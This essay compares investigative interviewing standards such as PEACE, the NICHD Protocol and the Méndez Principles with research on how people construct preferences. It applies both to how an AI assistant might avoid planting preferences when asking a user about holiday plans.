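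The steps towards the subject are the weakest part of the script. A child with nothing to report may have to turn down half a dozen hints, each plainer than the one before. If the child talks about something else, the interviewer offers to come back to it later and asks about another thing that may have happened, so the child can tell that the interviewer has a particular event in mind. ISPCAN reminds interviewers that there may have been no abuse, and lets them stop and arrange another meeting if the child seems to be holding back. But a child who is holding back can look much like one who has nothing to tell. Missing real abuse could leave a child in danger, which justifies the risk of pressing a child who has nothing to tell, but an assistant planning a holiday has no such justification.

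### The Méndez Principles

In 2016 Juan Méndez, then the UN's Special Rapporteur on Torture, called for an international standard for interviews by police and other state officials. A committee of 15 worked on it for four years with the advice of more than 80 experts from over 40 countries, and adopted the Méndez Principles in May 2021. The six principles are that effective interviewing:

1. follows science, law and ethics;
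2. is a whole process of gathering accurate and reliable information, with legal safeguards throughout;
3. identifies and meets the needs of vulnerable people;
4. requires specific training;
5. requires transparent and accountable institutions;
6. requires strong national measures to put it into practice.

The Méndez Principles apply to intelligence services and armed forces as well as police, and to witnesses and victims as well as suspects. They don't bind states or prescribe any one model, but the second principle includes practical instructions for before, during and after an interview that closely resemble PEACE. Before the interview, the authorities must give a detained person access to a lawyer and a doctor, and the interviewer prepares a plan. The interviewer should also postpone the interview if the person is exhausted, drunk or distressed, partly because such people are more suggestible.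 An AI assistant rarely knows that its user is tired. During the interview, the person explains in their own words before the interviewer probes for detail. Afterwards, the two review the information together, and the interviewer assesses how reliable it is and what still needs checking.

*Shifting Mindsets, Transforming Practice* (Sands, 2026) is a guide for governments on putting the principles into practice. It divides the work into three parts: making people aware of the principles and willing to accept them, changing national law and training, and getting help from foreign partners. Sands warns that reforms ordered from the top may never change how officers conduct interviews if middle managers remain unconvinced, because those managers supervise daily work and assess officers' performance. The guide leaves out the use of AI in interviews because that subject needs its own analysis.

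### From invitation to suggestion

All these methods start with open invitations and move to narrower questions in roughly the same order. Researchers who study child interviews divide the four types of question more finely and mark which ones they recommend. The examples below come from *Large Language Model (LLM) and Human Performance in Child Investigative Interviewing Question* (Järvilehto, Sun and colleagues, 2025), except the one about the plaster, which comes from *Developmental Differences in Children’s Learning and Use of Forensic Ground Rules*.

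| Type of question | Example | In child interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Broad invitation | "Tell me what happened." | Recommended |
| Cued or focused invitation | "Tell me more about choosing the plaster." | Recommended |
| Directive | "What game did you play?" | Recommended |
| Option-posing, yes/no | "Did you play with dad?" | Not recommended |
| Option-posing, multiple-choice | "Did you go to the park with Kate or Miller?" | Not recommended |
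| Suggestive | "Did your dad do something bad to you?" | Not recommended |

Järvilehto and colleagues also recommend short encouragements such as "Go on", and advise against repeating a question.

Multiple-choice questions are therefore not recommended, even when the options are neutral. A child can choose Kate or Miller without remembering the park, and may not think to say that it was somebody else or that they never went. ISPCAN still allows option-posing questions at the end, and the UN allows them at the end of each topic. The invitation that follows such a question returns the child to their own account. It also helps to check the answer, since a child who only guessed "Kate" will probably have little to say about her. An assistant that opens with two to four ready-made options, as in the tool that Anthropic describes for developers, is starting with a kind of question that these interviewers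 leave until the end.

You can't always tell a question's place in the order from its wording. "I know that you have something bad to talk about, tell me!" ends like an invitation, but Järvilehto and colleagues count it as suggestive. The ISPCAN script's first prompt about the suspected abuse is similar, except that it uses "may have happened" instead of "I know" and leaves out the word "bad". Those are real differences, but a nervous six-year-old may not notice them.

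### The rules they share

All interview protocols for children include open invitations, rapport building and ground rules, and many include practice at recalling events, according to *The NICHD investigative interview protocol* (2016). Adding the methods for adults gives eight rules. Not every method states all eight, and the reasons for the rules differ.

An interviewer should plan with rival hypotheses, because people who think they know what happened ask about little else. According to the Méndez Principles, interviewers who want a confession are more likely to ask leading questions and to read other evidence as proof of guilt. In a UN example, a patrol officer sees a stranger carry a television out of a house whose owner the officer knows. The man may be a thief, but he may also have bought or borrowed the television or be taking it for repair, or the officer may have the wrong house.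 *International perspective on guidelines and policies for child custody and child maltreatment* describes a similar rule for child interviewers, who should test hypotheses without bias.

Interviewers use their list of possible explanations to decide which subjects to cover, and then ask about each subject openly. Joen's interviewer has at least four explanations in mind but asks only for "all the contact you have had with this location". Reading the list out, as in "Did you buy it, borrow it, or are you taking it to be repaired?", would give a thief three excuses and an honest man three answers that may all be wrong. An assistant that thinks of four things a user might want could also ask an open question, rather than offer the four as buttons.

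Interviewers explain the ground rules early because the witness and the officer are not equals. A witness may think that an officer's question must have an answer, or that correcting the officer would be rude. The Méndez Principles describe people who say yes without thinking, usually to get the interview over with, and people who say what they think the interviewer wants to hear. Telling witnesses that they can say "I don't know" or "that's wrong" removes one reason for such answers. Interviewers usually just tell adults the rules but have children practise them, perhaps because a child who nods at a rule may still not dare to use it with an adult.

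Interviewers begin with an open question to protect the evidence as well as to help the witness remember. Every question carries some risk of leading the witness, so a long answer to one open question is safer than the same facts collected through twenty questions. Details the witness gives before the interviewer has mentioned any can't have come from the interview, though they may have come from a newspaper or another witness. Once the interviewer has asked more specific questions, nobody can find out what the witness would have said without them.

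When asking for more detail, the interviewer should reuse only the person's own words. If a child has mentioned choosing a plaster, the interviewer can say "tell me more about choosing the plaster", but not "tell me about the nurse" unless the child has mentioned a nurse. Even a paraphrase can change the account. If a witness says that a man "came up to" her and the officer asks what happened after he "went for" her, she may not correct the phrase because the question is about what happened next. The phrase then becomes part of the account, and both of them may forget who introduced it.

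The interviewer should also hold back what they already know until late in the interview. If evidence comes out too early, the person may simply repeat it or say what they think they ought to. Holding it back protects innocent suspects, because they can give an explanation before anyone could accuse them of inventing it to fit the evidence. It also makes it harder for guilty suspects to invent such an explanation. For the same reason, interviewers of children leave out the suspect's name even when summarizing the allegation. But suspects have a legal right to know enough about the accusation to challenge an arrest, and the interviewer may delay evidence but not lie about it. The United Nations recommends telling suspects openly that there is evidence and that they will hear about it later.

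The rule against rewarding answers is probably the hardest to follow, because friendly people reward them all the time. The United Nations warns that "Right" can sound like approval and "Really?" like doubt. It suggests "I see" and "I understand" to show attention, though the difference is largely one of tone. The rule exists because a person who notices which answers please the interviewer can give more of them, and because agreement can make a guess feel like a memory, as it did for the people who guessed where a character was bleeding. Interviewers can still be warm. In the guidelines for children, support should not depend on what the child says, so the interviewer can thank the child for talking but not for naming someone. ISPCAN's interviewers say "you are right" during the practice questions, but only about things like the child's own age.

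Interviewers record everything because nobody can judge an answer without the question that produced it. A written statement that "the man wore a baseball cap" reads the same whether the witness or the officer first mentioned the cap. The recording has to cover the whole interview, not just the confession, and officers should avoid informal talks about the case beforehand for the same reason. Under the Méndez Principles, the camera should show the interviewer as well as the interviewee, because people who see only the interviewee get a distorted impression. Recording also frees the interviewer from taking notes, which makes it easier to listen.

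Finally, the interviewer reads the account back so that the person can correct mistakes and add what is missing. This safeguard is weaker than it seems. The United Nations points out that accepting a written account is like answering a closed question, because someone else has chosen the words and the easiest reply is yes. The Méndez Principles add that a badly worded summary can itself contaminate what the person remembers. So the interviewer reads slowly, encourages changes, and records each one, or notes that there were none. Even then, a tired witness may agree to a summary as readily as the October user would agree to "So, a week at the beach?"

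## Did the new interviewing rules work?

The rules mostly work when interviewers follow them. Witnesses say more in answer to open questions than to narrow ones, and more of what they say is right. But researchers who listened to recordings of ordinary police work found that many officers trained in the rules didn't use them.

### More details, and a few more mistakes

In a typical experiment, people watch a film or a staged event, and interviewers then question some of them with the cognitive interview and the rest in a more ordinary way. Across 42 studies with nearly 2,500 interviewees, the cognitive interview raised the number of correct details by 0.87 standard deviations and the number of wrong details by 0.28. The typical person given the cognitive interview therefore reported more correct details than about four fifths of those interviewed the ordinary way. Accuracy hardly differed,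 with 85% of details correct in the cognitive interview and 82% in the ordinary one.

Suppose an ordinary interview produces 50 details, 41 right and 9 wrong, and a cognitive interview produces 80, 68 right and 12 wrong. The cognitive interview gives the detective 27 more true details and 3 more false ones, without showing which are which. The extra details are more useful to someone who can check each one than to a jury that can't.

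The extra mistakes probably come from the instruction to report everything. Horry (2020) describes the same two increases in a version of the interview that witnesses complete on their own, and notes that a 2010 meta-analysis by Memon, Meissner and Fraser found them for the cognitive interview. Horry suggests that people lower their threshold for reporting what they recall. A witness told to leave nothing out will mention a half-remembered scarf they would otherwise have left out. Someone asked for everything they might like from a week off would presumably mention some passing fancies too, so an assistant shouldn't assume that a longer answer reflects firmer preferences.

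### Why precise answers are often wrong

The College of Policing's *Witnesses' own words and open questioning* (2020) grades the research evidence on open questions in general as "moderate". The grade is based on ten laboratory studies, in which open questions tended to produce more information, and more accurate information, than closed ones. Some studies used students and others used adults from the general population, including people with learning disabilities. The grade seems fair, because the result is consistent but comes entirely from laboratories.

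The same guideline reports, based on six laboratory studies of students, that witnesses are more accurate when they can choose how precise to be than when the interviewer makes them be specific.

A witness saw a man leave a shop some time between 9:00 and 9:30 but has no idea when in that half hour. If the officer asks when the man left, the witness can say "between nine and half past" and be right. If the officer asks for a ten-minute window, the witness has to guess, with a one in three chance of being right. For a five-minute window, the chance falls to one in six. The narrower answers look better, though, because "9:15 to 9:20" sounds like it came from someone who checked a clock. An answer can also be too vague, and "some time that day" would be safe but useless. People who can choose how precise to be usually try to give an answer that is both likely to be right and useful.

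Closed questions make it harder for people to say only what they know. A witness who is asked "Was it before or after quarter past?" has to pick one unless they are bold enough to answer "I couldn't say". An assistant creates much the same problem when it offers four holiday budget bands to a user who knows only that they don't want to spend a lot.

### Interviews with real children

Researchers have studied the NICHD Protocol mainly in real investigations, and much of that research comes from the protocol's developers. *A structured forensic interview protocol improves the quality and informativeness of investigative interviews with children* (Lamb, Orbach and colleagues, 2007) reviewed field studies from four countries that compared interviews using the protocol with similar interviews without it. With the protocol, interviewers asked at least three times as many open-ended questions and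 about half as many option-posing and suggestive ones. They also asked the riskier questions later in the interview.

In a study of four- to six-year-olds, about half of the information came in answer to open prompts, the same proportion as with older children, although the younger children said less overall. Many practitioners had doubted that open questions would work with children this young. Prompts that returned to an action the child had mentioned, such as "Tell me more about the touching", worked best at every age.

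Most of these results concern what interviewers ask and how much children say. Investigators seldom know what happened, so it is harder to establish whether the children's accounts were truer. A few field studies were able to check, and found that answers to open prompts were more likely to be accurate. Since the laboratory results agree, it is reasonable to believe that the protocol makes children's evidence more reliable, though nobody can say by how much. Lamb and colleagues also hoped that fuller accounts would help police find corroborating evidence, but as of 2007 nobody had tested this.

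### True and false confessions

An interviewing method can look successful with suspects because it produces confessions, some of them from innocent people. A 2014 meta-analysis by Meissner and colleagues therefore analyzed two kinds of study separately. Five field studies showed which methods were associated with confessions in real cases, but not which confessions were true. In 12 experiments, the researchers knew which confessions were true because they had arranged for some mock suspects to be guilty and others innocent.

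According to Schell-Leugers (2026), both the accusatory approach, best known from the Reid technique, and the information-gathering approach of PEACE can produce more true confessions than simply asking, but the accusatory approach carries a substantially higher risk of false ones. Information-gathering interviews reduce false confessions without losing true ones.

Mock suspects don't face prison, so the difference could be larger or smaller in real police interviews. The direction of the difference is easier to trust, because it fits what is known about pressure and leading questions. The result also shows why the number of confessions is a poor measure of an interviewing method. An assistant's designers would make a similar mistake if they judged its questions by how many users went on to book something.

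### PEACE in real police interviews

In the first evaluation of PEACE, officers who took a pilot course in 1992 interviewed better afterwards, and the improvement was still there six months later. Police in England and Wales then set out to give all 127,000 operational officers a week-long course.

In 2001 Colin Clarke, a police officer, and Rebecca Milne, a psychologist, reported to the Home Office on the results of the training. They assessed recordings of 177 interviews with suspects and 75 with witnesses and victims, from six police forces. Mary Schollum's 2005 review for New Zealand Police, *Investigative Interviewing: The Literature*, gives their findings in detail.

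The witness interviews were much worse. The officer made a real attempt to get the witness's own account in only 38% of them, and in 62% the officer never asked whether the witness wanted to add or change anything. The assessors judged that 29% of the interviews produced a comprehensive account, and they were frustrated to hear how easily a better interviewer could have got more. The average interview lasted 50 minutes, but the officer spent only about a quarter of that time asking questions and listening.

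Clarke and Milne also found no significant difference between how trained and untrained officers interviewed witnesses. About half of each group needed training. The comparison is somewhat imperfect because untrained officers had picked up some of PEACE from colleagues, but if the course had worked well, trained officers should still have done somewhat better.

Suspect interviews were better. Clarke and Milne concluded that these interviews had become more ethical since a well-known 1992 study, and rated 13% of the interviewers as skilled. Trained officers did better mainly at meeting legal requirements, such as explaining the suspect's rights, and less at questioning. The assessors still thought that one interview in ten might have breached the Police and Criminal Evidence Act.

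The contrast makes sense because the confession scandals had made police and courts watch suspect interviews closely, while nobody was watching witness interviews. Someone talking to an assistant is more like a witness than a suspect, so the most relevant part of PEACE here is witness interviewing, which officers learned least well.

### Why officers who know the rules break them

Interviewers of children have the same trouble. Lamb and colleagues cite studies from the United States, Britain, Canada, Sweden, Finland and Israel in which interviewers seldom used open-ended prompts. Many of these interviewers had extensive training, knew the recommendations and believed they were following them. Interviewers commonly give one open invitation and then switch to other questions, according to earlier research cited in *Children's Elaboration of Forensically Relevant Information in Response to Invitations*.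 The Nuffield Foundation's *Timely disclosures mean timely interventions* (2019) reports that almost all experts accept the protocol's principles, but that researchers could not assess how closely police and social workers in Britain follow them.

Part of the reason is practical. Milne, Griffiths and colleagues (2019), in *The cognitive interview*, point out that an officer who has to write down everything a witness says can hardly let them talk without interruption. Officers also say they lack time and find the full cognitive interview too cumbersome to use in every situation, from a few questions at the roadside to a long recorded interview. Many still ask witnesses to report everything, but no longer ask them to recall events in a different order or from another viewpoint.

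Habit matters too. Milne and colleagues cite a suggestion that people under pressure fall back on their everyday way of talking, whatever they learned in training. Everyday talk is full of option-posing questions, such as "beach or city?" when friends are planning a trip. Asking them feels like ordinary helpfulness, so interviewers have to keep resisting the urge.

That may be why a single course does so little. *The Effects of Intensive Training and Ongoing Supervision* (Lamb, Sternberg and colleagues, 2002) compared four ways of training 21 experienced interviewers. One group learned only the theory, and a second also practised a structured opening to the interview. The third and fourth groups practised the whole protocol and then met for a day each month to review their recent interviews. The fourth also received individual comments on every interview. The researchers compared 96 interviews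 conducted after the training with 96 matched interviews the same people had conducted before it.

Only the interviewers who had the full protocol and the monthly meetings clearly improved. The individual comments made no detectable difference, but a study with about five interviewers per kind of training could easily have missed a modest effect. In a related study, interviewers asked fewer open-ended questions and turned to narrow ones sooner in the six months after supervision and feedback ended, and the children gave less information from free recall. Officers who took advanced courses in Britain also lost some of their more complex skills within a year. Israel now requires people who interview children to keep attending sessions where they review one another's work.

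Clarke and Milne found that interviewing was better where it was supervised, even occasionally, but in 2001 only 13 of the 43 police forces in England and Wales trained supervisors to assess interviews. Knowing the rules is weak evidence that an interviewer will follow them, so someone has to keep listening to the interviews. The same caution applies to an AI assistant that has been told not to ask leading questions.

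### When open questions are not enough

Even interviewers who use the NICHD Protocol get about a quarter of their details from option-posing and suggestive questions. Bad habit explains only some of this. A child may describe an assault without mentioning a legally important detail, such as whether it happened once or several times, so the protocol has interviewers ask about this after the first account.

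Open questions also do little for someone who doesn't want to talk. In research that Lamb and colleagues cite, more than a third of suspected victims did not report abuse in a formal interview, including children for whom there was clear evidence of it. Researchers later revised the protocol with such children in mind.

The College of Policing accepts that officers making urgent decisions may need specific facts and have no time for a long account. It quotes an officer who asks direct closed questions in fast-moving events, for example to find out whether to go after the offenders. It still advises open questions wherever possible, and urgency may rule them out less often than people assume. Staff who answer emergency calls tend to ask many leading questions, but researchers found that a brief instruction to report everything drew significantly more information from callers than the usual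 questions did, especially in descriptions of people. Few requests to an AI assistant are as urgent as an emergency call, so lack of time is rarely a good reason for the assistant to start with a list of options.

### How New Zealand went backwards

New Zealand Police had ample opportunity to learn not to use unfair methods to get confessions. In 2005 they published Schollum's review, which advised that such methods are never justified. *Evaluation of the Implementation of Investigative Interviewing Training and Assessment (Level 1)* (2010) describes how they trained staff in PEACE and set up a system to accredit them, under a strategy adopted in 2008.

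In December 2016 four men broke into Lois Tolley's home in Upper Hutt, and she was shot dead. Detectives on the case later used a different method, the Complex Investigation Phased Engagement Model (CIPEM), which replaced confrontation with empathy. Interviewers pretended to befriend the suspect. Over three days they coaxed one man into saying he had shot her, although he had repeatedly denied any involvement and his description of the crime did not match the known facts.

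Justice Simon France refused to admit the confession as evidence. He strongly criticised the interviews, noting that the police had persistently rejected the man's denials. The case against the man ended in September 2021. By February 2022 prosecutors had also dropped the charges against two other men, because of problems with other witnesses. The murder remains unsolved, and the police have abandoned CIPEM.

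The interviewers using CIPEM were friendly, which PEACE encourages, but they feigned the friendship, which PEACE forbids, and they behaved as if they already knew the answer. The suspect's lawyer, Robert Lithgow, called it "fake mateyness". They didn't shout, as the detectives in Cardiff had shouted at Stephen Miller, so CIPEM didn't look like a return to the old methods. A force can therefore be friendly without keeping the open mind that was the point of the new approach. AI assistants are usually friendly too, but that doesn't make their questions neutral.

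### Who follows the Méndez Principles now

In *Effective Interviewing, Not Torture* (2026), Méndez and Barela, who both helped create the Méndez Principles, report that the principles exist in 24 languages and that United Nations bodies regularly cite them. In 2024, a California state commission issued guidance requiring certified courses to have an empirical basis and barring them from teaching deception or methods associated with false confessions. More than 5,500 officers there have trained in science-based interviewing in three years. In Brazil, a programme run with police academies and the Ministry of Justice has reached more than 16,000 professionals in 24 states. Ukraine has continued its reforms during the war, and Thailand has strengthened its laws on recording and legal assistance, though old habits of seeking confessions persist.

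Most of these figures are counts of people trained, the same measure that misled police in England and Wales. A recent Brazilian study, *Implementing the Méndez Principles in a Confession‐Oriented Culture* (2026), has the same limitation. In it, 484 police candidates took an eight-hour theory course and filled in a questionnaire before and after. After the course they approved more of recommended techniques and less of the others, and some of the largest changes were on open and closed questions. But the questionnaire measured only what the candidates approved of, and earlier trainees also approved of open questions while asking closed ones. The Brazilian national programme may do better because it has a standard way of assessing skills and 52 instructors who also supervise.

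Méndez and Barela acknowledge that the Council of Europe's anti-torture committee, which inspects police stations, still finds delayed access to lawyers, inadequate recording and wide use of informal questioning outside the rules. In July 2026, Therese Maria Rytter, a member of the principles' steering committee, described progress in Europe as encouraging but uneven. The United Kingdom and Norway have well-established models, and countries such as Ireland, the Netherlands and Sweden have made important progress. Elsewhere, some police still question suspects as "witnesses", which avoids the safeguards. Rytter finds that seeking confessions is most entrenched where institutions continue to reward it.

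## Do people have preferences waiting to be found?

A witness has an event to remember, but a user planning a week off in October may have no clear preference to report. If they do have one, an assistant can follow the interviewer's rules almost unchanged by asking openly, adding nothing, and reading the answer back. Otherwise, there is no existing preference to distort, and an open question may only get "I don't mind".

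*The Construction of Preference* (1995), by the psychologist Paul Slovic, opens with a joke about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. Similarly, people might have preferences but sometimes misjudge them, they might know their preferences accurately, or they might have none until somebody asks. Slovic thought the evidence mostly favoured the third view.

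### Working out an answer from a few values

In 1991, Baruch Fischhoff described two extreme views of people's values. In one, people already hold an articulated value on every question they might be asked, so an interviewer only has to word the question clearly. In the other, people hold a few basic values and must derive the rest from those when asked. In *Knowing What You Want* (1980), Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein had already called it "an article of faith" among researchers that careful questioning brings out values people already have.

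If the October user has articulated values, they could have ranked a beach, a city and a week at home before opening the chat. The only problem with asking "Beach or city?" would then be that it leaves out their favourite, and a third button for staying home would fix that.

Now suppose they have only basic values. They know they are tired, they like warm weather, money is a little tight and they haven't seen their parent since spring. They still have to turn this into a plan for seven days, and the question affects which facts they start from. "Beach or city?" makes them think about the weather. A third button marked "Stay at home" might not help much, because a user who is picturing the sea may not connect staying at home with being tired or seeing their parent.

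### Two bets that change places

The best-known evidence that people build their preferences while answering comes from gambling. In a study that Lichtenstein and Slovic ran on the floor of the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas, players considered pairs of bets such as this one, with each chip worth 25 cents:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 11 in 12, to win 12 chips | 1 in 12, to lose 24 chips | 9 chips won |
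| Long shot | 2 in 12, to win 79 chips | 10 in 12, to lose 5 chips | 9 chips won |

Over twelve typical plays, the safe bet wins 132 chips and loses 24, and the long shot wins 158 and loses 50. Both come out 108 chips ahead, or 9 per play, so a player could reasonably prefer either.

Players first chose whether they would rather play a safe bet or a long shot, and about half chose each. Later they gave the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of the players who had chosen the safe bet, 87% put a higher price on the long shot. Psychologists call this a preference reversal, in which a person ranks two things one way when choosing between them and the opposite way when pricing them.

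The inconsistency can cost money. Suppose a player prefers the safe bet to the long shot, but values the safe bet at 8 chips and the long shot at 20. An experimenter sells them the long shot for 20 chips, lets them swap it for the safe bet, and buys the safe bet back for 8. The player now has no bet and 12 fewer chips, and the experimenter can start again. According to Slovic, some people kept to their answers even while this was happening to them.

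People may do this because a price is an amount of money, so when they set one, they pay more attention to the amounts they could win. They probably start from the 79 chips and don't adjust far enough downwards for the poor odds. When they choose between the bets, they pay more attention to the chance of winning. If this explanation is right, reversals should be rarer when the prizes aren't money. When researchers replaced the cash with prizes such as a week's cinema pass or a dinner for two, the rate of reversals fell from 41% to 24%.

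People also give extra weight to whatever seems most important when they choose. In a study by Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic, people considered two road safety programmes, one of which saved more lives but cost more for each life saved. Of those asked to choose, 67% took the programme that saved more lives. Others saw the same figures with one missing, and filled it in so that the programmes were equally attractive. Someone who put the cost of the programme that saved more lives at 40 million dollars would presumably reject it at the 55 million shown to the first group. By this measure, only 4% favoured it.

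None of these questions is leading in the sense police interviewers use. "Which would you rather play?" and "What would you sell it for?" are about the same bets and don't suggest an answer, yet they produce different preferences. So an assistant could follow every rule in the interviewing manuals and still affect the result by asking the October user to pick a trip instead of asking what each trip would be worth to them. Slovic also warns against treating the choice as the true preference and the price as the mistake, since the data don't show which is which.

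### Preferences that people discover

Economists disliked this result because their theories assume that people have one consistent ranking. David Grether and Charles Plott designed an experiment to discredit the result, with safeguards against thirteen objections. One objection was that people might behave oddly because psychologists were running the study, so economists ran this one. The reversals remained. Other researchers raised the stakes or put the money on the desk in front of the participants, and found much the same.

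Economists eventually made preference reversals disappear in experimental markets where people made the same decisions repeatedly, saw the results and paid heavily for inconsistency. In 1996, Plott drew on such evidence for what he called the discovered preference hypothesis, which holds that people have stable preferences but need practice and feedback before they can act on them. On this view, people's first answers are clumsy attempts that may not show what they want, just as a new driver may brake sharply without wanting to stop suddenly.

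On this view, "Beach or city?" would be a poor question for the October user mainly because it comes so early. A better assistant would let them try things on a small scale first, perhaps with a weekend by the sea in September, and ask again afterwards. But most people take only a few holidays a year and face no penalty for choosing inconsistently. Even if Plott is right, the user may never get enough practice to find out what they want.

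The market experiments may not show discovery either. Someone who loses money every time their answers disagree will learn to make them agree, whether or not they had a preference to begin with. Consistency alone therefore doesn't show that people found a preference they already had. To show that, experimenters would need people who started with different questions to settle on the same ranking.

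### Preferences that people recognise

Itamar Simonson (2008), in *Will I Like A "Medium" Pillow?*, accepts that the way options are presented often influences preferences, but argues that researchers have read too much into this. People find it hard to judge a quality such as firmness on its own, so they compare the options. Someone buying a pillow online may pick "medium" just because it sits between "soft" and "firm". They may still have a real preference, which they discover as soon as they lie down. Simonson calls preferences that people can have without knowing it "inherent".

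*The Synthesis of Preference*, a commentary on Simonson's paper, sums up the complaint that researchers chose methods that made their effects as likely as possible but made the studies less like real decisions. Two gambles with exactly the same average result do look like such a case, and so does a user with no strong feelings about beaches or cities.

If Simonson is right, an assistant should show people examples as well as ask them questions. It could describe a quiet day at home and a wet afternoon in Lisbon, and see which one the user likes more. *DimSteer* (2026) applies a similar idea to writing with a language model. A writer may not think to ask for a warmer or less deferential message, but may recognise that they want one when the software offers a control for it.

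In *Beyond expert users* (2026), Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin tested whether examples and explanations help people answer. They asked 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater and questioned them about ten features, such as the neckline and the material. Participants could answer, ask for examples or ask for a technical explanation. All of them needed help with at least one feature. They stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples they had asked for, and 75% of the time after explanations.

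These figures show that examples help people answer, but not where the answers came from. Someone who looks at three necklines and types "V-neck" may have recognised an old liking, formed a new one or picked the best of the three pictures. Saracay and colleagues describe their users as constructing preferences, but in their formal model each user has a target item in mind from the start and only becomes aware of more of its features. That is closer to Simonson's or Plott's view than to Slovic's. An assistant can't plant anything in such a user, or in the simulated users who already had a full description of their image.

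*Preference construction and preference stability* (2008), a reply to Simonson from Slovic's side, argues that the idea of an inherent preference is unclear and that a preference can be stable even if the person constructed it. It also argues that the circumstances of a choice can influence both what people expect to enjoy and how much they enjoy the result. If so, even a good week at the beach doesn't prove that the user had an inherent preference for beaches, because they may have enjoyed it partly because they had spent a month looking forward to the sea.

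### Most people have some of each

The positions are closer than they sound. Slovic's claim is about choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgery, and nobody thinks people construct a dislike of liver each time they see a menu. There is also evidence that answers can be fairly steady on difficult subjects. *Impact of discussion on preferences elicited in a group setting*, a study of how people value different states of health, found little sign that reflection changed their preferences, though a minority may have developed theirs during the questioning. Payne and Schkade asked people what they would pay for five environmental programmes and found that the amounts depended heavily on the order of the questions. But people valued preventing oil spills most, however the researchers asked.

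A single user probably has preferences of every kind. The October user may have wanted to see their parent for months and could easily say so. They may hate crowded promenades but not realise it until they arrive at one. If someone asks whether they would rather spend Wednesday in Seville or Cádiz, they will have to make up a preference on the spot. The assistant can't tell in advance which kind it is asking about, though a familiar subject and a quick, detailed answer are reasonable clues.

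### A building code for preferences

If people often build their preferences while answering, survey designers should work out how to help them do it well. In *Valuing Environmental Resources*, Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1993) addressed this problem for surveys that ask how much people would pay to protect a wetland or clean a river, a question few people have ever considered. They wanted survey designers to work like architects helping to build a value, rather than archaeologists uncovering one. They recommended breaking the decision into parts, asking how much each part matters, and adding up the results.

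The October user might give rest a weight of 5, seeing family 3 and warm weather 2, and then score each plan out of ten on all three. If home scores 8, 10 and 2, it totals 74. If the beach scores 6, 0 and 9, it totals 48. But if the assistant leaves family off the list, home drops to 44 and the beach wins with 48. Whoever writes the list can therefore decide the outcome, even when the user can check all the arithmetic.

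*Measuring Constructed Preferences* (Payne, Bettman and Schkade, 1999) proposes a "building code", the closest thing in preference research to an interviewing protocol. The code describes faults that can occur as people construct preferences and gives guidelines for reducing them. One fault is a myopic frame, in which people consider too narrow a part of the decision. The question "Beach or city?" has this fault because it treats the choice of a trip as the whole decision about the week.

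How to ask depends on the purpose of asking. Someone who wants to predict a choice should ask under conditions like those in which the person will make it, including the hurry and distractions, while someone who wants to help the person choose well should remove those influences. An assistant predicting which hotel a user will book tonight therefore needs different questions from one planning a week away that the user will be glad they took.

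The building code and the police rules conflict in one respect. An officer mustn't mention a baseball cap before the witness does. Under the building code, leaving out a serious alternative is a fault, so an assistant may need to mention a week at home before the user does. It can partly satisfy both by asking an open question first and then raising serious alternatives the user left out.

The building code has been tested much less than the police rules. Anderson and Clemen (2013), in *Toward an Improved Methodology to Construct and Reconcile Decision Analytic Preference Judgments*, tried it with two people who managed oyster habitats. The managers first practised the judgments on an unrelated problem, using values the researchers gave them, then on a familiar decision, and only then on the real one. They did not appear to give the most important attribute the extra weight that people usually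 give it when choosing. This is encouraging, but the study had only two participants, and an assistant could hardly take a user through all these stages before booking a hotel.

Weights and scores may also suit some values badly. Satterfield (2001) argues in *In Search of Value Literacy* that direct, emotionally neutral questions are a poor way to get people talking about ethical values, and tries out more indirect methods that use stories. Visiting an ageing parent, for example, is partly a duty, and someone who would never rate it out of 10 may talk about it readily when asked how the last visit went.

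### Four signs that a question planted the answer

As with the user who had leave to use up, a question can help form a preference without planting it. A person may also have no preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), which concerns the human ratings that companies use to train AI models, distinguishes constructed preferences from answers people give without having any attitude, as when a user types "beach" just to get the assistant to move on. It also distinguishes them from answers that follow features that shouldn't matter, such as surface wording or the order of the options.

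If a person would have answered differently to a neutral wording that gave them the same information, that suggests the assistant planted the answer, but it doesn't prove it. The tired user would have answered differently, but so would a user who hears "Is there anyone you've been meaning to visit?" and remembers their mother. That question is less neutral than "What would you like from the week?", but it changes the answer by reminding the user of something they really want. In the two bets, choosing and pricing are both neutral ways of asking, so when the answers differ, neither can serve as the standard for the other. It is also hard to write a neutral question that is equally informative. Removing the word "beach" from a question also removes the useful reminder that some beaches are still warm in October.

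A preference may count as planted if the person disowns it on learning how it arose, saying, for example, "I only said beach because you asked." This test respects the user's own judgment, but people can reject a good idea because of where it came from. The user with leave to use up might have loved a week in the sun, but drop the idea out of embarrassment that it came from a chatbot's stock question. People also keep ideas that they ought to disown. Witnesses confuse what they saw with what an interviewer mentioned, and a user can just as easily insist that a beach holiday was their own idea. Explaining the influence also takes care, since "Did I talk you into this?" is a leading question.

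How long a preference lasts doesn't show where it came from. Plenty of real wishes are brief. Someone can want soup on a cold evening and not the next morning, and a user who has lost interest in the beach by Thursday may still have wanted to go. A planted preference can also last for years, especially once the person has paid a deposit, told friends and started to look forward to the trip.

Willingness to pay is an imperfect test of what people want. Economists would use it to check a stated preference, and a user who says "beach" but won't pay for the train probably didn't mean it. But people in the betting experiments reversed their preferences even with real money at stake, so a choice involving money can depend on the question as much as a free one does. Paying little doesn't prove indifference either, since a user may badly want to see their mother and be unable to afford the fare.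 In another study that Slovic describes, people tended to choose cleaner air over a better computer but to put a higher price on the computer, presumably because they had some idea what computers cost.

### A working test

Each sign fails alone, but together they help to make the earlier definition of a planted preference more exact. A preference is planted to the extent that both of these are true:

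1. The person would probably not have arrived at it if the question had given the same relevant information without favouring an answer.
2. The person would give it up after learning about the main alternatives and how the question influenced them, and after having time to think about the matter itself.

The user who had been looking at pictures of the Algarve doesn't meet the first condition, since they would have said "beach" anyway. The user with leave to use up meets only the first, because they still like the idea of sun after considering a week at home. The user whom a question reminded of their mother also meets only the first. The tired user meets both. The words "the matter itself" exclude the embarrassed user, who would give up the beach because of their opinion of chatbots rather than beaches.

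Whether a preference lasts and whether the person will pay for it are evidence about the second condition. This evidence is most useful while the user can still change their mind. For example, the assistant learns a good deal when someone cancels a booking they could have kept at no extra cost, but very little when someone keeps a non-refundable one.

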